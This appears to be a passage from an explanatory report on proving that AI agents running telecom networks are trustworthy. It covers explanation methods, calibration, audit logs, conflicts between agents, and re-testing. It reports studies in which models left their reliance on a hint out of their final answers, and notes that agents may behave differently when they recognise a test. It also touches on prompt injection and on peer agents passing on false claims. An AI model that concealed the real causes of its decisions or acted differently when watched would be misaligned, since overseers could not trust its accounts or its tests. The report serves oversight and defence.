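| Utilisation of layer 1 | Throughput on layer 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 10 |
| High | Typical | 30 |
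| Typical | Low | 20 |
| High | Low | 60 |

The score rises by 50 points when both measurements change. High utilisation adds 20 points if it changes first and 40 if it changes second. Low throughput adds 10 points if it changes first and 30 if it changes second. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

*Utilisation: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30*

*Throughput: (10 + 30) / 2 = 20*

The two values add up to the full 50 points. Ten measurements have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so programs usually avoid working through all of them. If the largest value belonged to something irrelevant, such as a site's serial number, engineers would know that the model had learned to rely on the wrong information. However, the values don't show that 20 of the 50 points appear only when both conditions hold. They also describe the model, not the network, so they can't show whether switching on the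 antenna helped anyone.

After deployment, Ericsson used a method called Autonomous Policy Explanations to summarise past decisions in plain language. An engineer can ask, "When do you activate an antenna?" In Ericsson's example, the answer lists two conditions. One is low throughput on layer 2, with a figure of 86%. The other adds high utilisation of layers 1 and 3, with a figure of 67%.

Ericsson does not say what these percentages measure. If 86% is the share of activations that happened when throughput was low, the controller may also have often left the antenna off in the same conditions. If it is the share of low-throughput periods in which the controller activated an antenna, the other 14% need an explanation. In either case, the summary covers only situations the controller has already encountered.

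Ericsson credits the two methods with winning the customer's trust for the move from a simulator to the live network. Ericsson does not report how many mistakes the methods revealed, so the case shows that explanations can persuade a customer, but it does not show how well they would expose a bad controller.

Ericsson has a method that explains why the antenna-tilting controller chose to tilt an antenna up rather than down. Another method predicts the later results the controller expects, which helps when an action makes service worse at first but better afterwards. Ericsson has also used an LLM to put the output of such methods into sentences. One answer gave three sets of conditions for an action, the most common of which occurred 15.52% of the time. Engineers can recalculate that figure from the data, so they don't have to trust the LLM.

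### Why an LLM's own account is weaker evidence

An agent's decision is harder to explain with these methods because the agent's input may be thousands of words instead of a few measurements. Ericsson mentions software that shows which words the model weighted most, but a heavy weight on "B2" does not show what the model concluded about B2. The easiest alternative is to ask the model why it made the decision. Many LLMs also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

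A model produces an explanation of its actions in the same way as any other text, so the explanation can be wrong about the model itself. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't easily observe that process, so they look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model may answer "no" to a question and also to its opposite, with plausible reasoning each time. An engineer could test for this by asking "Did router B2 fail before router B3?" and "Did router B3 fail before router B2?" If they failed at different times, one of the answers should be "yes". The paper found that models that reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

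Another test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and an honest explanation of the answer should mention it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (2026) looked separately at the reasoning and at the final answer. For three models, the difference was enormous.

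| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three models mentioned the hint in their reasoning much more often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, and *Lie to Me* reports large differences between model families, so an operator can't assume that a figure for one model applies to another. But an engineer who read only their final answers would almost never have learned about the hint, so an operator should also save the reasoning if the provider makes it available.

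The same paper found that models were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking a rule. Neither experiment used network tasks, but a senior manager who blames B2 in a ticket also applies social pressure. An agent might agree with the manager and then justify its choice with alarm counts.

### What a reviewer can still learn from the reasoning

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. The evaluation group METR made this point in the title of a 2025 reply, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026). One reason to agree is that a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it probably can't trace a packet through ten routers that way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors into a model's reasoning and tests whether they change what follows. As its title suggests,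 the reasoning can be decorative or necessary, depending on how difficult the task is.

A reviewer can also check each claim in the agent's reasoning. If the agent writes that B3 has 4 Gb/s to spare and the telemetry shows 1 Gb/s, the reviewer has found a serious error, whether or not that claim influenced the decision. If every claim is true, that is only weak evidence that the reasoning explains the decision, because the agent may have left out the real cause.

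Engineers can look for such a cause by changing the input. Ericsson suggests measuring how much an LLM's output changes when its prompt does. Suppose an agent blames B2 in nine of ten runs when the ticket includes the manager's opinion, but in only three of ten without it. The opinion affects the agent's diagnosis, even if no explanation mentions it. The comparison takes 20 runs, which is too slow for most urgent repairs but reasonable for an investigation or a test before deployment.

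### Telling a customer why a request failed

Customers usually want to know why they did not get what they asked for. In Ericsson's design, a customer's intent passes from a business system to a service system and then to separate systems for the RAN, transport and core. Reports sent back up through these systems can explain why the operator rejected the intent, why the network can't meet a requirement, or why an action or a measurement was necessary.

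Ericsson's example is a network slice, a part of the network with agreed performance for one customer. The report lists the slice as "degraded" because it did not meet the requirement for end-to-end delay, which is accurate but not very helpful. Suppose the customer asked for a delay of at most 10 milliseconds, but the radio access network takes 4, the transport network 7 and the core 2, for a total of 13. If the operator had planned on 4 milliseconds for transport, the report can list transport as the cause and give the excess of 3 milliseconds.

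Ordinary code can fill in all these numbers from measurements. An LLM might make the wording friendlier, but it should not decide what caused the delay while it writes the message. The report should also include a reference number for finding the original measurements. An engineer may need the name of the slow router, but a customer normally doesn't, and publishing it could help an attacker.

Ericsson uses explanations to find out why a model predicts an upcoming violation. Some are counterfactual, meaning they identify a change that would have altered the prediction. For example, "With 10% less traffic on this link, the model would not predict a violation" gives an engineer a repair to consider. It doesn't prove that the repair would work, since the model may have learned a coincidental correlation.

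### When 95% confidence means 95%

Agents often attach a confidence score to a diagnosis or proposal. RCR Wireless News reports that Cisco says trust in autonomous operations depends partly on confidence scoring. A score is useful only if the operator knows how often diagnoses or proposals with that score are correct. Scores are well calibrated if they match those rates, so that, for example, about 95% of proposals with 95% confidence are correct.

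Suppose an operator checks 200 past proposals.

| Stated confidence | Proposals | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 82 | 13 points |
| 70% | 100 | 68 | 2 points |

A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps according to the number of proposals in each group:

*0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 2 = 7.5 percentage points*

The average makes the agent look better than it is at 95%, where accuracy matters most because the operator is most likely to let it act alone. At 82% accuracy, automatically isolating a router reduces total disruption only if a wrong isolation causes less than about 4.6 times as much disruption as a correct one prevents. At 95% accuracy, the limit is 19 times.

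Good calibration alone does not make scores useful. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which proposals need a closer look. High scores are also hard to verify. If 50 proposals with 99% confidence all prove correct, the true error rate could still be about 7%, by the same calculation as for the policy gate.

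A score between 0 and 1 may not be a probability. BiAn's scores for suspected devices can change a lot from run to run, but Alibaba uses them to rank the devices, which doesn't require calibration. An operator who wanted to isolate every device that scored above 0.6 would first have to check how often such devices are faulty.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An investigator shouldn't have to depend on explanations or scores. For each run, the operator should keep:

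- the agent's identity and the task it received
- the model's version, its standing instructions and its full input
- the text it produced and every tool call, with the results
- each automatic check, with the version of the rules it used
- each approval, with the approver's name and what the approver saw
- the network's state before and after the change

TM Forum's *If you can't prove it, you can't sell it* similarly calls for access records that establish who accessed what, when, under which authority and why the system allowed or refused it. The AI company CTGT, in slides for a workshop at the UN's telecom agency, says that "approved" means nothing unless the record identifies the policy behind the approval. For example, if an operator tightens a rule on Tuesday, someone investigating a change made on Monday needs to know which rule applied that day.

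The operators' alliance NGMN told Fierce Network that agent identities are important for audits and for investigating incidents, but that it does not know how many operators use them yet.

The operator has to save the model's output as well as its input and version, because a rerun may give a different output and a cloud provider may withdraw an old version. The amount of data is manageable. If a run makes 20 calls to the model and each call takes 200 kilobytes, the run needs 4 megabytes. A run for each of the 2,377 anomalies that Alibaba's automation resolves in a week would add less than 10 gigabytes. Protecting privacy is harder, because the inputs may contain subscribers' data and the operator has to control who can read them.

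An attacker, or an employee who made a mistake, may want to change a log later. A tamper-evident log makes this visible:

1. A program calculates a hash of the first entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry.
2. It stores that hash in the second entry, then calculates a hash of the second entry and stores it in the third, and so on.
3. If somebody edits the second entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the third.
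4. Someone with full access could recalculate all the later hashes, so the program regularly sends the newest one to a separate system that the same people can't change.

This protects entries only after the program has written them, so it cannot detect an action that was never logged or an entry that was false from the start. The code that runs the agent's tools, not the LLM, should therefore write the log. Engineers can also compare this log with the routers' own logs. If a router recorded four changes and the agent's log has three, either somebody else made the fourth or the agent made it without using its tools.

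### TM Forum's move from trust to proof

Few operators seem to have such evidence ready. In *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success*, Newman reports on a TM Forum and IBM survey about AI in general, which covered AI decision-makers at 130 operators. It found that 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that an outsider could review. Most of the confident operators would therefore have trouble convincing anyone else, though their systems may still be trustworthy.

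Newman, TM Forum's chief analyst, separates governance, which sets the rules, from assurance, which requires evidence that people and systems follow them. The survey tested whether operators were deploying AI faster than they could govern it. It found that deployment and governance were advancing at about the same pace, but that there was a gap in assurance. Newman argues that occasional statements from auditors won't work for autonomous systems and that operators should collect evidence continuously. In separate TM Forum research that IoT Insider describes, 43% of operators were already investing in the governance, audit and assurance they need to give customers control over how AI behaves.

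TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent, you cannot scale autonomy* describes a joint demonstration by operators and suppliers. In it, only approved agents can operate, software checks each action against the operator's rules, engineers can watch what the agents do, and the system saves evidence for critical actions. TM Forum's *Agents that understand telecom. Trusted autonomy for production* describes a related project that aims to let agents from different suppliers prove their decisions.

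The first project won an award at a 2026 industry event where it showed its system, but TM Forum's account gives no figures on how many bad actions the system stopped. The project also aims to bring agents into governed production within hours. That may be enough time to register an agent and set its permissions, but it is probably too little to find out whether the agent's repairs are safe, which can take thousands of test tasks, as in NetArena.

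By the autumn, TM Forum was urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). It is also working on trust levels for operators' AI, and Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* reports that it plans a "Trustworthy AI Governance Certification". By Newman's own distinction, a governance certificate would show that an operator has good rules. Its value to a customer will depend on whether the assessors also examine evidence from running systems.

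Pearce asks how much autonomy operators can give an agent if they can't prove what it did, why it did it, and whether it stayed within its limits. Good records can establish what the agent did and whether it stayed within its limits. Why it acted is harder to establish, for the same reasons that an LLM's own account is unreliable. Even proof of all three would not show whether the change was good.

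### After a bad change

In the earlier example, an agent moved a branch office's traffic to router C. An engineer approved the change at 9:00, and the agent applied it at 9:40. A minute later, customers whose traffic shared the link from C to D began losing packets. When asked why it moved the traffic, the agent said the link had enough spare capacity. An investigator would need the following records.

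| Question | Record | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| What changed at 9:40? | Commands in the agent's log and in the routers' logs | Router A began sending the office's traffic to C |
| What information did the agent have? | The model's full input and the tool results | The digital twin put the link's load at 4 Gb/s, as of 8:30 |
| What was the real load? | Telemetry from the link | 6 Gb/s from 8:45 onwards |
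| What did the automatic check test? | The result, the data and the version of the rules | A predicted load of 9 Gb/s on a 10 Gb/s link, so it passed |
| What did the engineer see? | A copy of the approval screen | The 9 Gb/s forecast, without the age of the data |
| What else had changed? | Change records from every team | Another team had moved 2 Gb/s onto the link at 8:45 |

The times are reliable only if all the clocks agree. If C's clock were two minutes fast, the packet loss might seem to have started after a different change. The investigator also needs access to the logs during the outage, so the operator should keep a copy outside the network that the agent manages.

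With these records, the investigator can see that the agent used its data correctly and that the data was out of date. The operator should update the twin more often and show reviewers the age of the data. If the saved input had instead given the load as 6 Gb/s and the model had written 4, the outage and the agent's explanation would have been the same. But the model would have misread a correct number, and updating the twin more often would not have prevented the outage.

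## Several agents acting on one network

The branch office's customers lost packets because two teams had each made a reasonable change to the same link. Agents can interfere with each other in the same way. Testing each agent alone won't reveal this, because nothing else is changing the network during the test. Agents that work well alone can fail together in four ways, which often combine.

| Mechanism | Example |
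|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | One agent saves energy by switching off a cell that another agent needs for coverage |
| Errors passed from agent to agent | A diagnosis agent blames the wrong router, and a repair agent builds its plan on that diagnosis |
| Errors kept in shared memory | An agent stores "cell B is idle at night", and other agents still rely on it months later |
| False or mistaken claims by a peer | An agent reports spare capacity that does not exist, because it misread its data or fell for a prompt injection |

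### Two agents and one cell

Suppose cells A and B serve a small town. An energy agent switches off any cell with a load below 20%. A coverage agent acts when more than 5% of phones have a weak signal. It first raises the power of a neighbouring cell and, if that isn't enough, switches the missing cell back on. At night, B has a load of 10%.

| Time | What happens | Power use | Phones with a weak signal |
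|---|---|---|---|
| 01:55 | Both cells are on | 1,800 W | 2% |
| 02:00 | The energy agent switches B off | 1,000 W | 12% |
| 02:05 | The coverage agent raises A's power | 1,300 W | 7% |
| 02:10 | The coverage agent switches B on and returns A to normal | 1,800 W | 2% |
| 02:15 | The energy agent switches B off again | 1,000 W | 12% |

The cycle takes 15 minutes, so B shuts down 24 times in a six-hour night. If 40 phones use B, they change cells up to 1,920 times in total. The energy agent can report 24 successful shutdowns and the coverage agent 24 repaired gaps, so each looks successful by its own measure.

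The oscillation saves about 2.6 kilowatt-hours. If the operator accepted weak signals for 7% of phones at night, B could stay off with A at higher power, which would save 3 kilowatt-hours without switching. If the limit has to stay at 5%, B should stay on. Giving either agent a better model would not resolve this, because both are already doing what the operator asked.

Radio engineers have known about such conflicts since 4G. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reviews 106 papers on them. In one common case, a load-balancing program lowers a setting to move phones out of a crowded cell, while another raises it to stop phones from moving too early, and neither reaches its target. In Open RAN, which lets operators combine control programs from different suppliers, the newer command replaces the older one, and the program that sent the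 older one is not notified.

The survey sorts conflicts into three types:

- In a direct conflict, two programs want different values for the same setting, such as whether B is on.
- In an indirect conflict, they change different settings that engineers know to be related. Antenna tilt and the load-balancing setting, for example, both shift the boundary between two cells.
- In an implicit conflict, nobody knew of a connection. An energy program may switch off one of a cell's frequency bands, and a program responsible for service quality then finds that speeds have dropped for no apparent reason.

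Ordinary code can detect direct and indirect conflicts before a change takes effect, but it can detect implicit conflicts only afterwards, when service has got worse.

### A correct measurement and a wrong conclusion

Agents that share goals can also mislead each other. They often exchange conclusions instead of measurements, for example over the Agent2Agent protocol. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, and authentication shows who sent it and that nobody altered it, but neither shows whether the conclusion is right.

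*Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a cell fails and its phones all try to reconnect through a neighbouring cell. Their connection requests fill the control channels, so phones that were already connected can't get permission to send data, and use of the data channels falls below 2%. An agent that knows only normal data traffic concludes that the cell is idle and recommends switching off one of its frequency bands. An energy agent switches the band off, which turns temporary congestion into an outage, even though the usage figure was correct and the recommendation arrived intact from a genuine sender.

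The error can then spread. *From Spark to Fire (2026)* models how agents adopt a false statement by reusing each other's text, until most of them hold it and continue to do so. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs (2026)* adds that repetition can make a claim look better supported, and that well-connected agents spread errors widely. For example, if three agents report that a cell is idle because they all read the same message, a fourth agent may mistake their reports for three independent sources.

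### The October 2026 study of trust between agents

In October 2026, Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *6G Reasoning Agent Societies*, studied how well a network can detect unsupported claims. Each agent reads only some of a cell's measurements. It sends its neighbours scores from 0 to 100 for user traffic, signalling and trouble with phones changing cells. For each message, the trust system works out what an agent with the sender's measurements should have reported. It then calculates

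*trust = certainty the sender claims / distance between the actual and expected message*

and turns the result into a weight between 0 and 1. An agent that makes a confident claim without data to support it should therefore get little weight.

Suppose an agent with no data on user traffic gives it a score of 70. The system penalises that claim. Another agent has data that suggest a score of about 35, but it reads the unsupported 70 and reports 52 instead. According to the paper, the 52 passes the check because the second agent has data on user traffic.

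The paper proves that checking agents one at a time misses exactly this kind of influence:

*total divergence = sum of the separate checks + dependence between the messages*

Dependence is never negative, so separate checks can underestimate the total but never overestimate it. To measure the gap, the researchers gave five agents running Mistral 7B measurement reports like those a radio network produces.

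| Which messages the agents read | Share of the divergence that separate checks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Those of their neighbours in a chain | 13% |
| Everyone's | 23% |

When the checks miss 23% of the divergence, they overstate trust by a factor of 1.3. These percentages are shares of divergence, not error rates. The 10% arises without any messages, because all five agents read one shared measurement, and agents that read the same correct number tend to agree. The other 13 points come from reading each other's messages. Mistral also produced the expected messages, which the paper says makes the separate checks find too little divergence. According to the formula above, using a different model in that role would probably bring the hidden share below 23%.

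The study's results on speed come from simulated networks without LLMs. Agents in a chain took more than a second to agree once there were 13 of them, while agents in a grid took under a second with up to about 170 agents. Networks with many well-placed shortcuts took 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at every size tested. In a long chain, agents within three links of each other agreed in about 0.3 seconds.

These times assume that a round of exchange takes 10 milliseconds. Ordinary code can average scores that fast, but an LLM can't generate new ones that fast. In another of the group's experiments, a small model took 0.95 seconds per response on average, so 30 rounds with a new response in each would take nearly half a minute instead of 0.3 seconds. The process also brings scores closer together whether or not they are correct, so agents can quickly agree on a wrong score.

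### One correct agent against four

The same group tested the trust formula on a simulated version of the reconnection storm. Five agents used a telecom model with 1 billion parameters. Four of them, including the one that had to decide, mistook the storm for an idle cell. The fifth, which read the signalling measurements and had been trained on such storms, identified it correctly.

When the deciding agent ignored the others, it never chose the correct action. With the trust formula, it chose correctly every time, and the formula added about 1.5 milliseconds per message. A simple filter that discounts the agent that disagrees most would have done badly, because it ranked the correct agent last.

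However, this success depended on the mistaken agents being unsure. The correct agent claimed a certainty of 40, while the others claimed about 3. The correct agent's message was further from the expected one than the energy agent's, at a distance of 6.7 compared with 2.6. If the energy agent had also claimed 40, it would have received more trust than the correct agent, unless its distance had more than doubled. This is a serious weakness because LLMs are often confident when they are wrong.

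Chergui and colleagues also consider agents that want different outcomes and therefore have a reason to exaggerate. They borrow a result from economics. If *d* is the gap between the actions two agents prefer, as a share of the full range, then the number of levels one can credibly report to the other is at most

*(−1 + √(1 + 2/d)) / 2, rounded up*

An agent can credibly distinguish three levels, such as low, medium and high, when the gap is 5%, but at 25% only one level remains and its reports carry no information. The result assumes that agents calculate their own advantage perfectly, which LLMs don't. Still, it is a good reason to let agents read important measurements directly instead of relying on each other's reports.

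### Errors that stay in memory

If the agent that misread the storm stores "this cell was idle", another agent may find the entry weeks later and switch off a band in similar conditions. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems (2026)* lists related problems, including outdated entries, unresolved contradictions and facts whose source is lost. An entry is safer if it includes the original measurement, its source and time, and an expiry date.

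Agents can also test facts before storing them. In *ConsistencyGate (2026)*, such a test reduced false entries by 32% and 27% on two collections of real conversations, so most false entries were probably still stored. It also rejected some true facts that the source had only implied. Filtering summaries for dangerous wording is not enough either. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents (2026)*, a summary of a hostile message passed a filter but still led another agent to write a hostile reply.

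Accurate records can mislead agents that retrieve an unrepresentative selection of them. In *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated one agent that saves radio bandwidth and another that keeps delays short. Both consult a record of past agreements. If they retrieve mostly recent successes, they don't learn which bandwidth allocations were too small.

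A more balanced retrieval method reduced the paper's measure of bias by a factor of 12.7 compared with a memory that favours recent entries. The agreements improved much less. Their average distance from a mathematically fair compromise was 7.00 without any memory, 4.89 with the recent-entries memory and 4.66 with the balanced one. The difference between the two memories is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The experiment also used fixed rules instead of LLMs, so it does not show how a real model would use such a memory.

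### First offers in a negotiation

People who negotiate tend to stay close to the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency in LLM agents. Two agents with a 1-billion-parameter model had up to five rounds to divide 60 megahertz of radio bandwidth and 40 gigahertz of processor capacity. One represented a broadband service and the other a service that needs very short delays. When their first offers were cautious, the agents often settled on more capacity than they needed.

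The researchers then drew the first offers at random from a range around the estimated need. Across 200 simulated negotiations, energy savings were as high as 25%. Average delays rose, but both services stayed within their limits.

The random offers were also lower than the fixed ones, so the experiment changed two things at once. If the cautious estimate for the broadband service was 30 megahertz, the fixed offer was about 30, while the random offer was most often about 26. Some or all of the saving may come from the lower offers. A test with fixed offers of 26 would separate the two effects. Anchors can also help, as the optimiser's narrow range did for Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein's negotiators.

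Agents may have biases other than anchoring. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G (2025)* warns that an agent may give too much capacity to services with recent or frequent requests, and that a security agent may favour evidence for a threat it already suspects.

### Remedies and what they cost

A coordinator that makes the final decision could end the dispute over cell B by choosing one of the two stable solutions. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinator built from LLMs. One agent decides which new requests the network can accept and which control programs should serve them. If service then falls below an agreed level, another agent looks for a conflict and advises the first on its next attempt.

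On ten test cases, the coordinator met all the agreed service levels 28.6% more often than earlier methods and accepted more than 15 times as many new requests, probably because the earlier methods accepted very few. With a different model, adding the diagnosis agent cut the number of attempts by about a third. However, the coordinator discovers that an attempt has failed only after it has run on the network, so existing customers may suffer while the coordinator learns. The team also ran the system over real radio equipment, but only as a proof of concept.

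Agents can coordinate with fairly few messages. In the shared-memory simulation, going from two agents to eight raised the number of messages from 7 to 32, while the number of possible pairs rose from 1 to 28. But a coordinator's mistake can affect every agent under it, and a coordinator has no control over agents that someone else controls. Wadud and colleagues found no Open RAN specification for resolving conflicts between separate controllers, such as those on either side of a regional border.

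Locks are a simpler method, in which an agent reserves a setting for a certain time and ordinary code rejects other agents' changes to it. If the coverage agent could lock B on for two hours after each repair, B would go off three times a night instead of 24. But the lock could block an urgent change, so engineers need a way to override it. If two agents each hold a lock that the other needs, both may wait forever unless the locks expire. A lock on B also doesn't prevent conflicts through other settings, such as A's power.

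Conflict detection can cover related settings. According to *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN (2026)*, industry specifications let an operator accept one of two conflicting requests, reject both, postpone them or notify someone, but don't define how to detect conflicts. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN (2026)* describes a method that observes each program before deployment and predicts how much a conflict would harm service, giving more weight to programs that act more often. The method worked in a prototype but is hard to scale, because 100 programs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each software update may change how a program behaves.

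Reputation scores give more influence to agents with a good record. Chergui and colleagues propose a scoring rule that rewards honest reports. One such rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If an agent believes a storm is 70% likely and reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21. If it exaggerates to 100%, the expected penalty rises to 0.30. But agents earn most of their reputation in ordinary conditions, so an energy agent with a perfect record on quiet nights may still misjudge its first storm.

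### Do different models make different mistakes?

An operator can also ask a second model to check the first. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model (2026)* describes errors that are not independent with a simple formula:

*Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ*

A model makes an error when its *Z* falls below a threshold. *U* represents what makes a question hard for all models, while *ξ* is different for each model. The correlation *ρ* determines how much *U* matters. With *ρ* at 0.5 and the same 10% error rate, both models are wrong about 3.2% of the time. The second model would therefore be wrong on about 32 of every 100 proposals the first gets wrong, compared with 10 if their errors were independent.

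If the second model gives a different wrong answer, the disagreement still warns the operator. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but that answer often lost the vote. Network faults are a different subject, and nobody seems to have published a similar test on them, but this is strong evidence against assuming that models make errors independently.

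*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. Two more accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes but be worse at catching each other's. Choosing models for their differences helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models (2026)*, groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, but those groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. On a network, a person would have to handle the unanswered cases.

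Giving agents different data may help more than giving them different models. In the storm simulation, all five agents ran on the same small telecom model, and the one that was right had been trained on storms and read the signalling measurements. An operator could put part of that knowledge into ordinary code, as a rule that no agent may switch off a frequency band while connection requests are far above normal.

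## Why trustworthiness must be established again and again

A rule against switching off a frequency band when connection requests are "far above normal" works only while somebody keeps the normal level up to date. If a stadium opens next to the cell, a number of requests that used to indicate trouble may become typical for a Saturday, and a rule with the old normal level will block harmless changes. Tests from before the stadium opened are then no longer good evidence about the rule or the agent, even though neither has changed.

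In its June 2026 white paper, Ericsson calls AI trustworthiness a moving target. The company mainly means that engineers need new techniques to meet the old requirements, because LLMs and agents have arrived since it adopted its principles in 2019. A stronger version of the claim applies to each individual system. An operator that has shown an agent to be trustworthy will have to show it again, because the first result does not stay valid.

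### The argument

1. A test result holds for one combination of model, tools, network, attackers and authority.
2. All five change while the agent is in service.
3. A change in any of them can make the agent less safe, and nobody can reliably predict which changes will.
4. After a change, the operator therefore has to test again or stop relying on the old result.

An expired result may still be true. A car is probably just as safe the day after its inspection certificate runs out, but the owner no longer has current evidence that it is safe.

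Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five has a 5% chance per month of changing in a way that matters. If the changes are independent, the chance that none has changed is 77% after one month, 46% after three and only 5% after a year. In practice changes often happen together, but testing such a system once a year would clearly not be enough.

### Five things that change

Even a new setting can change how well a model works. In Liu and colleagues' router tests, switching on "thinking" helped one DeepSeek model and hurt another. Defences also may not carry over to a new model. Putting markers around untrusted records protected Llama much better than Qwen.

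Those comparisons are between different models. Successive versions of one model may differ less, though Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differed a lot in how well they resisted attacks. Bad results also go out of date, so an operator who rejected an agent in 2025 because it could not locate faults should probably test a current one.

Changing a tool can change how an agent behaves, even if the model stays the same. If a supplier rewrites a tool's description from "interrupts traffic on one port" to "clears most port faults", an agent may call that tool more often, although the tool's code is the same. Ericsson warns that the protocols connecting agents and tools have not been in production use for long, so operators should expect more updates.

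Networks change all the time. Belter and Głąbowski mention changes in traffic patterns, users' behaviour, topology and service requirements. Engineers speak of drift when live data move away from the data they used to build or test a system. Sometimes only the inputs drift, as when a cell becomes twice as busy as it ever was during testing. The meaning of an input can also drift. If 500 connection requests a minute used to signal a fault, and a software update then makes phones reconnect more often, the same rate may be normal for an evening. This second kind of drift is harder to notice because the agent has already received that number many times.

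The network also includes other agents. Belter and Głąbowski cite research on learning agents that share an environment, where each agent changes the conditions for all the others as it adapts. A new version of the energy agent can therefore invalidate a test of the coverage agent.

Letting a system adapt by itself helps with drift, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it also requires more monitoring and protection against bad updates. If an agent updates itself every night, each quarterly test covers only a version that runs for one day.

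Attackers change their methods, and a test can include only the attacks its designers thought of. An operator who had tried only ordinary prompt injections on Pasquini and colleagues' agents would have thought the agents safe and missed their vulnerability to false remedies.

Giving an agent more authority doesn't change its error rate, but it makes each error more harmful. Operators may overlook this change because only a permission in the software is different.

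### Why old tests lose their value

Tests would become less useful even if the system stayed the same, because a benchmark can't distinguish between agents once they have nearly solved it. If one agent passes 78 of 80 tasks and another passes 79, the difference could easily be luck, and one of them may still be much worse at handling faults that the benchmark leaves out.

Public tasks can also leak into a model's training data. Suppose an agent can solve 70% of new repair tasks but has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark. Its score will be

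*0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79*

and the extra nine points will disappear on the live network. Generating new tasks for each test, as NetArena does, prevents agents from memorising the exact answers. It doesn't help with faults that the generator never produces.

A third difficulty is that tests differ from live work. Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks* that engineers usually test a model on new data that resemble its training data. A good result is then evidence only about similar conditions. They recommend adding deliberately altered data and measuring how much of the model the tests exercise. Ericsson adds that nobody can work out in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so some sequences will first occur on the live network.

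An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In the UK hacking test of July 2026, the institute could not tell when the models understood that their actions were real. An operator can reduce this problem by making tests look like ordinary tickets, but it also needs evidence from the agent's real work.

### How new is the problem?

The requirements for trustworthiness mostly stay the same, while the evidence that a system meets them ages. Engineers must still be able to stop a bad change, for example, so operators can keep that requirement and rerun the tests. Ericsson agrees that the 2019 guidelines still apply but says that their interpretation must evolve. Human oversight can mean that an engineer reads every change a system drafts, but for an agent that acts a hundred times a second, it has to mean limits in ordinary code. A system that passes a test of the first kind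 of oversight still has to be tested for the second.

The need to re-establish trustworthiness is older than LLMs, because all safety-critical software changes. Router manufacturers issue updates, and operators have tested them for decades. Belter and Głąbowski also cite earlier research on "perpetual assurances" for software that adapts itself, which treats assurance as a process that lasts as long as the system runs. An operator's existing change process is therefore a good place to start.

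An engineer with the source code can compare two versions of an ordinary program. If only the clock function changed, the engineer can see that and focus the tests there. Two versions of an LLM may differ in billions of numbers, with no readable list of what they do differently. Operators therefore need broader tests after a model update than after most ordinary software updates. They may also be unable to choose when the update happens, because a cloud provider may update the model on its own schedule.

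### What freezing a model costs

An operator can avoid part of the problem by pinning the model's version, which means running one exact version until somebody decides to change it. The operator should also pin the standing instructions, settings and tool descriptions, since a change to any of them can alter the agent's behaviour.

Pinning the model stops only one of the five things from changing. At the invented rate of 5% a month for each, it raises the chance that nothing important changes in a year from 5% to 9%. Pinning the tools as well raises that chance to 16%, but the network and the attackers still change.

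A frozen model also misses improvements. If attacks on an operator's agents succeeded at the rates measured for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, staying with Opus 4.8 would mean almost three times as many successful attacks. Attackers would also have more time to study the frozen model. Its knowledge of router software would become outdated, although the operator can supply new manuals. If the provider withdraws the old version, the operator has to jump several versions at once, perhaps with little time to test.

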